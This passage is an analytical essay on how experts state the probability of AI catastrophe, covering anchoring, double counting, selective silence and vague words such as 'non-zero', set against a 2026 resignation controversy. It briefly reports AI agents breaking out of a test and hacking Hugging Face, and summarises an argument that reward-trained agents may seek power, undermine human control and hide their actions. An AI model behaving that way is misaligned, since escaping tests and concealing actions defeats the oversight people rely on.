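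Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe may anchor listeners less than the classic experiments suggest. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent is an expert's opinion rather than the result of spinning a wheel, so someone who knows nothing about AI may be quite right to move towards it. Only movement beyond what his opinion warrants counts as bias. The classic experiments also made people compare their answer with the anchor, which a reader who glances at a headline doesn't do. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (2020), David Shanks and colleagues found no reliable effect from numbers that merely appeared in the surroundings.

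Podcast interviews can come closer to the conditions of laboratory anchoring experiments. Jan Leike gave his range of 10 to 90 percent only after Rob Wiblin had offered the same one. Leike might have chosen it anyway, but Wiblin could have found out by asking for a range before offering one.

People with firm opinions seem hard to persuade, as the specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were. An anchor should have more effect on someone hearing the question for the first time.

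No experiment appears to have shown one group a high p(doom) and another a low one before asking both for their own estimates. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, whose estimates fell enormously when the institute asked for odds and listed ten examples. The examples, which went down to 1 in 10 million, may have acted as anchors, but the odds format could also explain the fall.

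Anchoring is a weak argument for refusing to answer, because a refusal doesn't remove the numbers a listener has already heard. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked Elon Musk on his podcast for the odds that AI destroys humanity, and Musk said 10 to 20 percent. A year later Cruz was repeating the figure on daytime television, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

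### One opinion counted three times

Published numbers also influence other experts, which causes a different problem. Suppose expert A publishes an estimate of 20 percent. B privately estimates 5 percent but respects A, so she averages the two and publishes 12.5 percent. C, who also privately estimates 5 percent, averages his figure with the mean of the two published ones, 16.25 percent, and publishes about 10.6 percent.

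| Person | Private estimate | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 12.5% |
| C | 5% | 10.6% |
| Mean | 10% | 14.4% |

B and C have behaved sensibly, since other people's opinions are evidence. The mistake belongs to the journalist who averages the three published figures as if they were independent. Such a journalist is double counting, because A's opinion is in all three. If a, b and c are the private estimates, the published mean is

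0.625a + 0.208b + 0.167c,

so A has nearly two thirds of the influence instead of one third.

The result also depends on who speaks first. If C had published before the others, he would have said 5 percent, B would have agreed, and A would have averaged 20 with 5 and published 12.5. The same three opinions would then have produced a published mean of 7.5 percent instead of 14.4.

Double counting also makes agreement look stronger than it is. In the table, the highest estimate is four times the lowest among private estimates, but less than twice the lowest among published ones. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found something similar in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students the same factual questions several times and let some of them see the others' answers between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more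 confident, but as a group they were no more accurate.

Hinton has given both his own impression (above 50 percent) and an estimate adjusted for other people's views (10 to 20 percent). A list that prints only the adjusted figure beside the names of the people he deferred to counts those people twice. Silence would prevent this, but so would publishing both figures, as Hinton did. The first figure is the right one for averaging opinions, and the second is the right one for readers who want Hinton's best estimate.

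### The price of the wrong number

Yudkowsky's "astrological sign" objection reflects a concern that people stop listening to a speaker whose number is too far from their own. A reader quoted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* called this "evaporative cooling", in which the members who disagree most with a group leave and those who remain become more alike.

Suppose five colleagues put the risk at 5, 20, 40, 60 and 90 percent, for an average of 43. They decide that anybody at 5 percent isn't worth listening to, and the average rises to 52.5. The person at 20 now looks odd, and if they exclude her too, the average rises to about 63, though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

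The post's writer thought the consensus among people who study the risk was useful to outsiders without time to assess the arguments, but warned against using it to sort people into camps. He also suggested asking separately how high the risk would be if somebody built superintelligence soon with present methods, so that the answer would reflect a prediction more than a mood.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people lose friends, jobs or readers for stating a p(doom), so the claim that it harms speakers rests on anecdotes. These come mostly from a small online community whose members know one another's numbers. Researchers who speak to the general public face other risks, as Evan Hubinger did.

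### A resignation and a percentage

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, mostly at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. In the thread, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and thought that stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

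Coxon's thread gave no probability. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a second post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

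Other researchers joined in. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that, in his experience, more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave a conditional answer without a number. He expected humanity to lose control permanently if somebody built superintelligence without better alignment, and said that most people could then die.

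*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had passed 150 million views by 10 September. Hubinger's first post had more than 10 million. The warning without a percentage therefore reached many more people than the one with it, although Hubinger made the story "vastly more explosive", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The 10 percent figure may have contributed less to this than his confirmation, as a senior employee, that Coxon was telling the truth about what his colleagues believed.

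The timing mattered as well. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which events that summer had dried out. The timing seems to explain the reaction better than the number itself does, since Hinton and others had been publishing similar numbers for years. Dario Amodei, for example, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

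Politicians responded within a day. Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" and said he found Coxon's thread highly concerning. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, urged Congress to pass a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Bill", and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, demanded hearings. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

But not all of this was a response to Coxon. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, five days before he resigned, according to Qubit's *Bernie Sanders benyújtja a szuperintelligencia tiltását és az AI-fejlesztések szüneteltetését célzó törvényjavaslatot* (2026). The bill would create a federal agency, close companies that broke its ban on superintelligence and imprison individuals for up to 20 years. Qubit also reports that analysts saw almost no chance that Congress would deal seriously with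 the gravest AI risks before the November elections.

President Trump responded that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". The heads of rival AI companies, however, agreed within days that development should slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

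### Blunder or marketing?

According to Axios, people widely saw Hubinger's post as "either a nightmare communications gaffe or a calculated dose of fear marketing". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. If the post was a gaffe, it should have frightened investors, and if it was marketing, it should have attracted them by suggesting how powerful the company's technology would be.

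Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the share sales. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He had made a similar accusation earlier, in October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Clark was frightening people to get rules that would suit Anthropic.

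Coxon's publicity was organised to some extent. He gave the story to the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked campaigners to help spread it. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. When a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties, he replied, "Not at all." But according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm had been arranging his interviews and had tried to book one for 9 September. If the report is right, his answer was at least misleading.

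Getting help with publicity doesn't show that Coxon's fear was fake. Pirate Wires didn't dispute what he said about the risk, and Lambert, who thinks estimating the chance of annihilation is "useless", believes Coxon was sincere. Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

Marketing also doesn't explain Hubinger's post well, because in it he told potential investors that Anthropic didn't know how to make its future product safe. Anthropic declined to comment to one outlet and referred CNN to his second post, about the low risk from present models. If the company had wanted the 10 percent figure to spread, it would probably have done more to promote it.

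A sincere warning can still be good for business. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the technology journalist Reed Albergotti concluded that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. He quoted the podcast host Liron Shapira, who agreed that the employees' worry was genuine but thought the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could work on.

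Later events didn't settle the matter. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 18 November in the largest share sale ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which fell to $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. Axios had mentioned a possible $2 trillion in September, but many things can change a share price in two months. The sale shows that a senior employee can put the chance of his company's technology killing everyone above 10 percent without driving investors away.

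Anthropic also faced criticism from people who take the danger very seriously. On the day of the sale, the Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks once put his own p(doom) above 80 percent, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the center accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. Supporters of faster AI development also signed the statement.

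Coxon, who gave no number in his thread, seems to have suffered more personally than Hubinger, who gave one. Lambert describes people picking through Coxon's account data and personal life. In November, Coxon told an audience at Stanford that his OpenAI shares were "blood money" but that he was keeping them because he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the attention had been hard on him, though he said he felt fine.

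On 26 November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quoted Hubinger's sentence that AI "could kill all humans" and called him an Anthropic safety lead, but left out his 10 percent figure, the ten-year timeframe and his second post. Its readers would have seen the same quotation if he had refused to give a number and written only the rest.

### Do audiences dislike uncertain advisers?

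A speaker may worry that her audience will respect her less if she admits uncertainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports result. They rated the advice in nine of the studies and chose between advisers in the other two.

The participants thought less of advisers who sounded unsure of themselves by saying they were "not sure". But they didn't mark advisers down for describing the outcome as uncertain, whether by giving a range, stating a probability or saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who gave certain advice.

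Neel Nanda's reply that he was "not particularly confident" in his answer therefore used the kind of wording that made those advisers lose respect. His answer on another occasion, "at least ten percent", probably would not have had that effect. The study gives less support to "10 to 90 percent", because a sports adviser whose range covered nearly every possible score might well have been respected less. Sports fans also find out who won, so over time they can learn that an adviser who says 60 percent knows what she is talking about.

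*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, immigration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others with a verbal warning that it was uncertain.

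People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. A range shows readers how large the error could be, whereas "there is some uncertainty" leaves them to guess. These results count against the idea that a speaker protects her credibility by replacing numbers with vague words.

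The experiments don't show that the public will trust a p(doom). Unemployment figures come from large surveys, and the ranges around them are narrow. Readers may trust a statistician who gives a margin of error because they assume she has counted something, and nobody giving a p(doom) has. The experiments also concerned existing facts, while p(doom) is a forecast about a disaster, often from somebody whose employer might cause it. The employer's role probably accounts for more of the hostility to Hubinger than his uncertainty does. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would object to Boeing building the aircraft, not to the imprecision of the estimate.

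### What silence costs

The Boeing comparison also counts against calling Hubinger's post a blunder. If a head of safety believed this about the next aircraft, passengers would want to know, and would be angrier if they learned later that she had kept it to herself. Coxon claimed that people at AI companies hold back in a similar way. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

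This is one man's account of conversations that nobody else can check, though Marks's remark about senior employees is consistent with it. Many of those executives had also given public figures. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had already spoken openly about the odds of extinction when millions of people discovered in September that AI researchers discuss them, so stating a number is not enough to make the public aware of it.

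Declining to answer can also damage the speaker. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton (2016), in *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst*, studied people who decline to answer questions about their own bad behaviour. Observers trusted them less than people who answered, and rated them below even people who admitted to something questionable. The people who declined didn't expect this. Giving a forecast is different from admitting bad behaviour, and an academic who says "I don't know how to estimate that" may lose nothing. But when an employee of an AI company declines to say how likely its products are to kill everyone, many listeners will assume that the answer is bad.

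Silence also distorts the published average if one side of the argument keeps quiet more often than the other. Suppose that 50 researchers privately put the risk at 2 percent and 50 put it at 30 percent, for an average of 16 percent. In a company where expressing alarm hurts people's careers, 40 of the worried researchers might refuse to answer, and the average of the remaining 60 answers would be about 7 percent. In a community that ridicules low estimates, 40 of the unworried researchers might refuse, and the average would be about 25 percent.

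## What do words such as "non-zero" and "serious" convey?

Some people who run AI companies publicly describe the odds of catastrophe without giving a number. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the risk "non-zero". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called it "big enough to take seriously". Paul Christiano, who in September 2026 joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, wrote of a "meaningful risk", though he added numbers in a note.

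"Non-zero" and "possible" mean only that a catastrophe could happen. "Unlikely" and "probable" give a rough idea of how likely it is. Calling the risk "serious" implies that somebody should act, and whether that is right depends on how probable the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what anyone could do about it.

### "Definitely non-zero"

Hassabis gave his first well-known answer in February 2024 on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, written by a listener, also summarises this interview. Hassabis said that the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun about the risk showed that nobody knew how large it was, and that putting a probability on it was nonsense. But he said he did know that the risk was non-zero and worth careful research.

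In July 2025 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis for his p(doom), which Fridman described as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis said he had no number because it "would imply a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and found that sobering enough. He didn't know how capable AI would become, how fast it would improve or how easy it would be to control.

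Taken literally, "non-zero" excludes only a probability of exactly zero. In 2023 the software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability of AI doom to that of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. A small room contains about 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the chance that they are all in the left half is 0.5 to the power of 10²⁶, a decimal with about 3 × 10²⁵ zeros after the point. That chance is still non-zero, so Booch could accept Hassabis's description of the risk as "non-zero", and so could Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99 percent.

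In conversation, "non-zero" suggests more than a probability above zero. People don't usually mention negligible risks, so a speaker who calls a risk non-zero implies that it is worth mentioning. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners also expect people to be as informative as the occasion requires. If a friend who has read your medical results says your chance of surviving is "non-zero", you will assume it is small, because she would have given you better news if she could. Similarly, someone who privately puts the risk from AI at 40 percent and calls it "non-zero" is telling the truth but will mislead most of her audience into thinking the risk is small.

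In August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief AI officer also said that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero", and added that she disagreed with Elon Musk's predictions, as Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is also above zero, so "not zero" doesn't show how her view differs from his, and neither does the "above 0%" that compilers of lists put next to such answers.

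"Probably non-negligible" is more informative. A risk is negligible if it is too small to affect what anyone should do, and for extinction that threshold is very low. Even a 0.01 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. By adding "probably", Hassabis indicated that he wasn't sure the risk was above whatever threshold he uses.

Suppose he draws it at 1 percent, and is 70 percent sure that further research would put the risk above that. His credence today must then be at least 0.7 × 1 percent, or 0.7 percent. But he also told Fridman that everything was "hugely uncertain", so he might give a 0.3 chance to research ending at 0.1 percent, a 0.4 chance to its ending at 5 percent and a 0.3 chance to its ending at 30 percent. His credence would then be

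0.3 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% ≈ 11%.

His words fit both figures, although one is about sixteen times the other.

The lack of precision is a good reason for Hassabis not to say "11 percent", but a weaker reason not to say "somewhere between 0.1 and 30 percent", which is plainly imprecise. His argument from disagreement has a similar weakness. Hinton's own impression is above 50 percent, and in 2024 LeCun put the risk below 0.01 percent. Someone who knew nothing else and trusted both men equally would average them to a little over 25 percent. She might reasonably use the range instead, but that range includes figures far more alarming than "non-zero" suggests.

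Hassabis's advice also depends on the size of the risk. He told Fridman that with so much uncertainty and such high stakes on both sides, the only rational approach was "cautious optimism", meaning carrying on with AI while putting perhaps ten times as much effort into studying the risks. He hopes that AI will cure diseases and end energy shortages, and he would worry about humanity's ability to cope with problems such as climate change without it. These benefits matter, but whether they justify the risk depends on the number he declines to give. If humanity faced a 5 percent chance of catastrophe without AI, and AI removed that danger, it would make survival more likely only if its own risk was below 5 percent. Few people would accept a 50 percent risk in return for cheaper energy. Hassabis must think the risk is low enough to justify carrying on, so his advice reveals a little more about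 his estimate than "non-zero" does.

### Three readings of "serious possibility"

Words that do express a likelihood can mean different odds to different people, as American intelligence analysts discovered in 1951. They had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

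Kent then asked the other analysts who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. They had argued over the draft and settled on a phrase they could all accept, apparently because each could read his own opinion into it.

Kent wanted analysts to attach fixed meanings to a few expressions. "Almost certain" would mean about 93 percent, "probable" about 75 and "probably not" about 30. He wanted to reserve "possible" for matters on which analysts couldn't estimate the odds at all, and he didn't want them to add adjectives to it, as in "serious possibility". Under this rule, Hassabis could say only that an AI catastrophe was possible.

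Several official bodies now have scales like Kent's, but the scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and the US intelligence agencies define four common expressions as follows.

| Expression | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
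| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 15 percent chance of AI catastrophe "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely", a word the analyst uses only for chances of at least 20 percent.

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers will follow it. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the scientists meant. When the sentences contained only words, people's answers for expressions such as "very unlikely" and "very likely" were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each expression, the answers moved closer to the official meanings, and people distinguished better between the expressions. The pattern was much the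 same in all 17 languages tested.

If people hear statements about AI in the same way, a researcher who calls catastrophe "very unlikely" will alarm them more than she means to, and one who calls it "very likely" will alarm them less. An earlier American study by Budescu's group found that people's readings also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Printing numbers beside the words helped regardless of those views. This matters for AI because a listener who thinks the danger is exaggerated can hear "a real chance" as 1 percent, while a frightened one can hear it as 40 percent.

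Listeners also adjust for tact. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a medical condition. People thought the probability was higher for deafness than for insomnia, because many assumed that the doctor was softening bad news. Listeners who think the head of an AI company is being tactful about extinction may therefore take "non-negligible" to mean a higher probability than the speaker intended. They may take it to mean a lower one if they think the speaker is promoting a product.

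### Why speakers like words and listeners like numbers

The exchange in which Fridman wanted a number and Hassabis offered words is typical. In *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities* (1990), Ido Erev and Brent Cohen had basketball experts describe the chances of various events in coming games to students who would bet on them. Most of the experts preferred to use words, while most of the students preferred to receive numbers. Erev and Cohen called this the preference paradox, since the same people often prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

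An expert who isn't sure whether a team's chance of winning is 60 or 70 percent may feel that "a good chance" represents her opinion better than either number. But a student deciding how much to bet has to turn "a good chance" back into a rough number without knowing what she was thinking. Words also protect the expert. If the team loses, she can say that a good chance was never a certainty, and nobody can work out how well calibrated she is.

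This last advantage matters less for AI catastrophe, because nobody could score a numerical forecast of extinction afterwards either. But a number can cause embarrassment well before then, because journalists can put it in a headline and colleagues can ask how someone who believes it can keep doing her job. "Serious" is much less awkward to defend, even though van der Bles and colleagues found that verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced readers' trust more than numerical ranges did.

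### Words that point towards the event or away from it

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions, as Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999). Participants read about a woman with migraine who was considering a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help her, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People take both phrases to mean roughly a 30 percent chance. Yet about nine in ten of those who read "some possibility" advised her to try the treatment, compared with about a third of those who read "quite uncertain".

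A simple test of an expression's direction is to add "because" and see what kind of reason follows. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help, because..." leads naturally to a reason it might work, such as success with similar patients, while "It is quite uncertain that the treatment will help, because..." leads to a reason it might fail. By choosing one of these phrases, a speaker also chooses which set of reasons her listeners will think about.

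"Non-zero", "meaningful" and "serious" direct attention towards the catastrophe, while "unlikely" and "low" direct it towards safeguards and the good behaviour of present systems. A speaker who begins "There is a non-zero risk, because..." would naturally go on to describe an AI system escaping from its makers. If a company spokesman and a campaigner both believe the risk is 3 percent, the spokesman could call it "very low" and the campaigner "very real" without either lying, but an audience that heard both would think they disagreed about the facts.

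Numbers avoid much of this, but not all of it. "A 3 percent chance of catastrophe" and "a 97 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe" also direct attention to different outcomes, though a listener can get from one to the other by subtraction, which isn't possible with "very low" and "very real". A number can also mean different things to different people. According to Axios, "10 percent" can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear a safety warning about a product.

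### Christiano's words and his numbers

Paul Christiano used several of these expressions in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on LessWrong in September 2026, and also gave the numbers needed to check one of them. He wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

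Christiano gave two reasons. First, AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. They could then design better systems, and within six months of full automation, algorithms might improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He believed this would produce superintelligence. Second, companies train their AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this worry was more than theoretical.

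Christiano then wrote the sentences that Axios quoted. Unless alignment becomes more robust before anyone builds superintelligence, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". Somebody who expects an event thinks it more likely than not, so Christiano puts the chance of losing control, under that condition, above 50 percent. "Could" means only that the chance of mass death is above zero. Both sentences could come from someone who puts the chance of losing control at 60 percent and the chance of mass death after that at 5 percent, or from someone who puts each at 95 percent. If superintelligence were built without more robust alignment, the first person would give mass death a 3 percent chance and the second about 90 percent.

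In an endnote to the sentence about "meaningful risk", Christiano estimated the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Axios didn't include these numbers. His estimates are for loss of control, which some or all of humanity might survive, so they aren't directly comparable with his 2023 estimates for most people dying and for an irreversibly damaged future.

The numbers reveal something that "meaningful" and "very near term" don't. If there is a 4 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year, there is a 96 percent chance of avoiding it. Since the chance of avoiding it for all three years is 85 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the last two years, given a safe first year, is

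1 − 0.85/0.96 ≈ 11.5%,

or about 6 percent a year. Christiano therefore expects the danger to grow by about half after the first year. His 15 percent also shows how much the direction of a phrase matters, because what he calls a "meaningful risk" is, on the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely".

He dealt with Hassabis's concern about false precision in one sentence, explaining that the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he didn't claim to have a model that could produce "precise or stable estimates". A careless reader may still have treated 15 percent as a measurement, but no one could have worked out that figure from the word "meaningful".

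The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment to the board is much milder. It quotes Christiano as saying that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that he is excited to help. Both comments are consistent with his personal statement, but few people who read only the announcement would guess that he saw a 15 percent chance of disaster within three years.

Some LessWrong readers thought that even Christiano's personal statement was softer than it would have been if he hadn't become a director. One considered this important context and suggested that people should extrapolate to what he would otherwise have written, though the same reader still found the post stark compared with his earlier writing. To extrapolate this way, people have to guess how strong Christiano's words would have been without the appointment and then what those words would have meant. A director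 can soften a number too, but he would have to replace 15 percent with another definite figure, which he might later have to defend.

### Words that call for action

The best-known statement about AI and extinction contains no probability of any kind. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Hinton and hundreds of others signed. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

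People can agree that a risk should be a priority while disagreeing about how likely it is. The benefit of working on a risk is roughly the harm the catastrophe would do multiplied by how much the work would lower its probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and thinks research could halve it expects a reduction of half a percentage point. Someone who puts it at 60 percent and thinks research could lower it only to 59.5 percent expects the same reduction. Both have equally good reasons to sign a statement calling the risk a priority.

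Leaving the number out let people with very different estimates sign the same sentence. If it had included "10 percent", people who put the risk at 1 percent or at 60 percent would have had to refuse, and governments would have seen experts arguing with each other instead of making a joint appeal. The disadvantage is that the signatories agreed on very little else. The sentence doesn't help anyone decide between funding more research and banning superintelligence, because that choice depends on how high the risk is and how far each measure would lower it.

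Altman has discussed the risk in words that don't reveal an estimate. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", which describes how bad the result might be but not how likely it is. In an October 2025 interview, he told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that the risk was "big enough to take seriously". That puts it above some threshold for attention, but the threshold for a risk of everyone dying could be 20 percent or a small fraction of 1 percent.

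Sam Altman came closer to giving a number in September 2026, three days after Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that he told her no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would have no problem disappointing OpenAI's investors if he had to pause or stop development. According to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), when she asked about people who speak of a 10 percent risk, he answered that it was unacceptable to take a 10 percent chance of killing everyone before the end of the decade. OKDIARIO adds that OpenAI had paused training its most powerful models until it could make a case that they were safe.

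Altman's 10 percent is a limit on the risk he would accept, not his estimate of the risk. It leaves open whether he would accept 1 percent. If no gamble is acceptable, anyone who thinks the risk is non-zero should stop. But Altman wrote on X a few days later that slowing down didn't mean stopping, so he presumably thinks some level of risk is low enough, or that stopping has its own risks.

In October Altman again stated his limit in words. He told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening", such as hacks and scams, in return for the benefits of AI, but that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk" such as a serious loss of control, as The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports. This separates two kinds of harm, but it doesn't settle how small the chance of the worse kind has to be before a company may continue, which a regulator would have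 to decide. Christiano says that the industry isn't on track to reach an acceptable level of risk, but he doesn't specify that level either. He and Altman could agree on every estimate of the risk and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

### The wording of official documents

Official assessments of AI risk also rely on words. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts prepared for governments, gives no probability of its own for a loss of control. The report notes that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm would be.

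An expert could accept both descriptions, because "implausible" is a judgement about likelihood and "likely enough to deserve attention" is a judgement about what to do. A catastrophe with a 0.5 percent chance of happening is implausible in the ordinary sense, and it is also well worth preventing if it would kill everyone. The report needed language that experts with very different views could sign, much as Kent's colleagues did, and it was at least open about the disagreement.

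Anthropic uses words of this kind about its own models. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, its researchers judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that one of its models would act on its own goals in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic changed its wording from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September.

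The change shows which way the company's assessment moved but not how far. "Very low" might mean about 1 in 1,000 and "low" about 1 in 100, which would be a tenfold increase. Or the two assessments might be almost the same, but on either side of the line between the categories. Anyone deciding how much extra protection the newer model needs would want to know which is true.

These ratings cover only the model that each system card describes, under the safeguards Anthropic had at the time, and not superintelligence or other companies' models. Hubinger could therefore accept a rating of "low" for his employer's latest model while putting the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and he said much the same in his second post. The two estimates concern different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that somebody at Anthropic is lying.

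### How much a word loses

A defender of verbal answers could reply that if nobody can tell a 6 percent risk of AI catastrophe from a 12 percent one, replacing both with "very unlikely" loses nothing useful.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this idea on forecasts about world politics in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament to match common verbal categories, including those that US intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy of the two versions. Rounding consistently made both short-range and long-range forecasts less accurate, and this result didn't depend on the forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent. The most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy, because their fine distinctions were more often right.

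A small calculation shows where the loss comes from. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the error due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the error added by stating q instead of p. Suppose the true probability is 6 percent. The US agencies' "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent, with a midpoint of 12.5. Rounding 6 to 12.5 adds 0.065², or about 0.004, to the expected score, making it about 7.5 percent worse.

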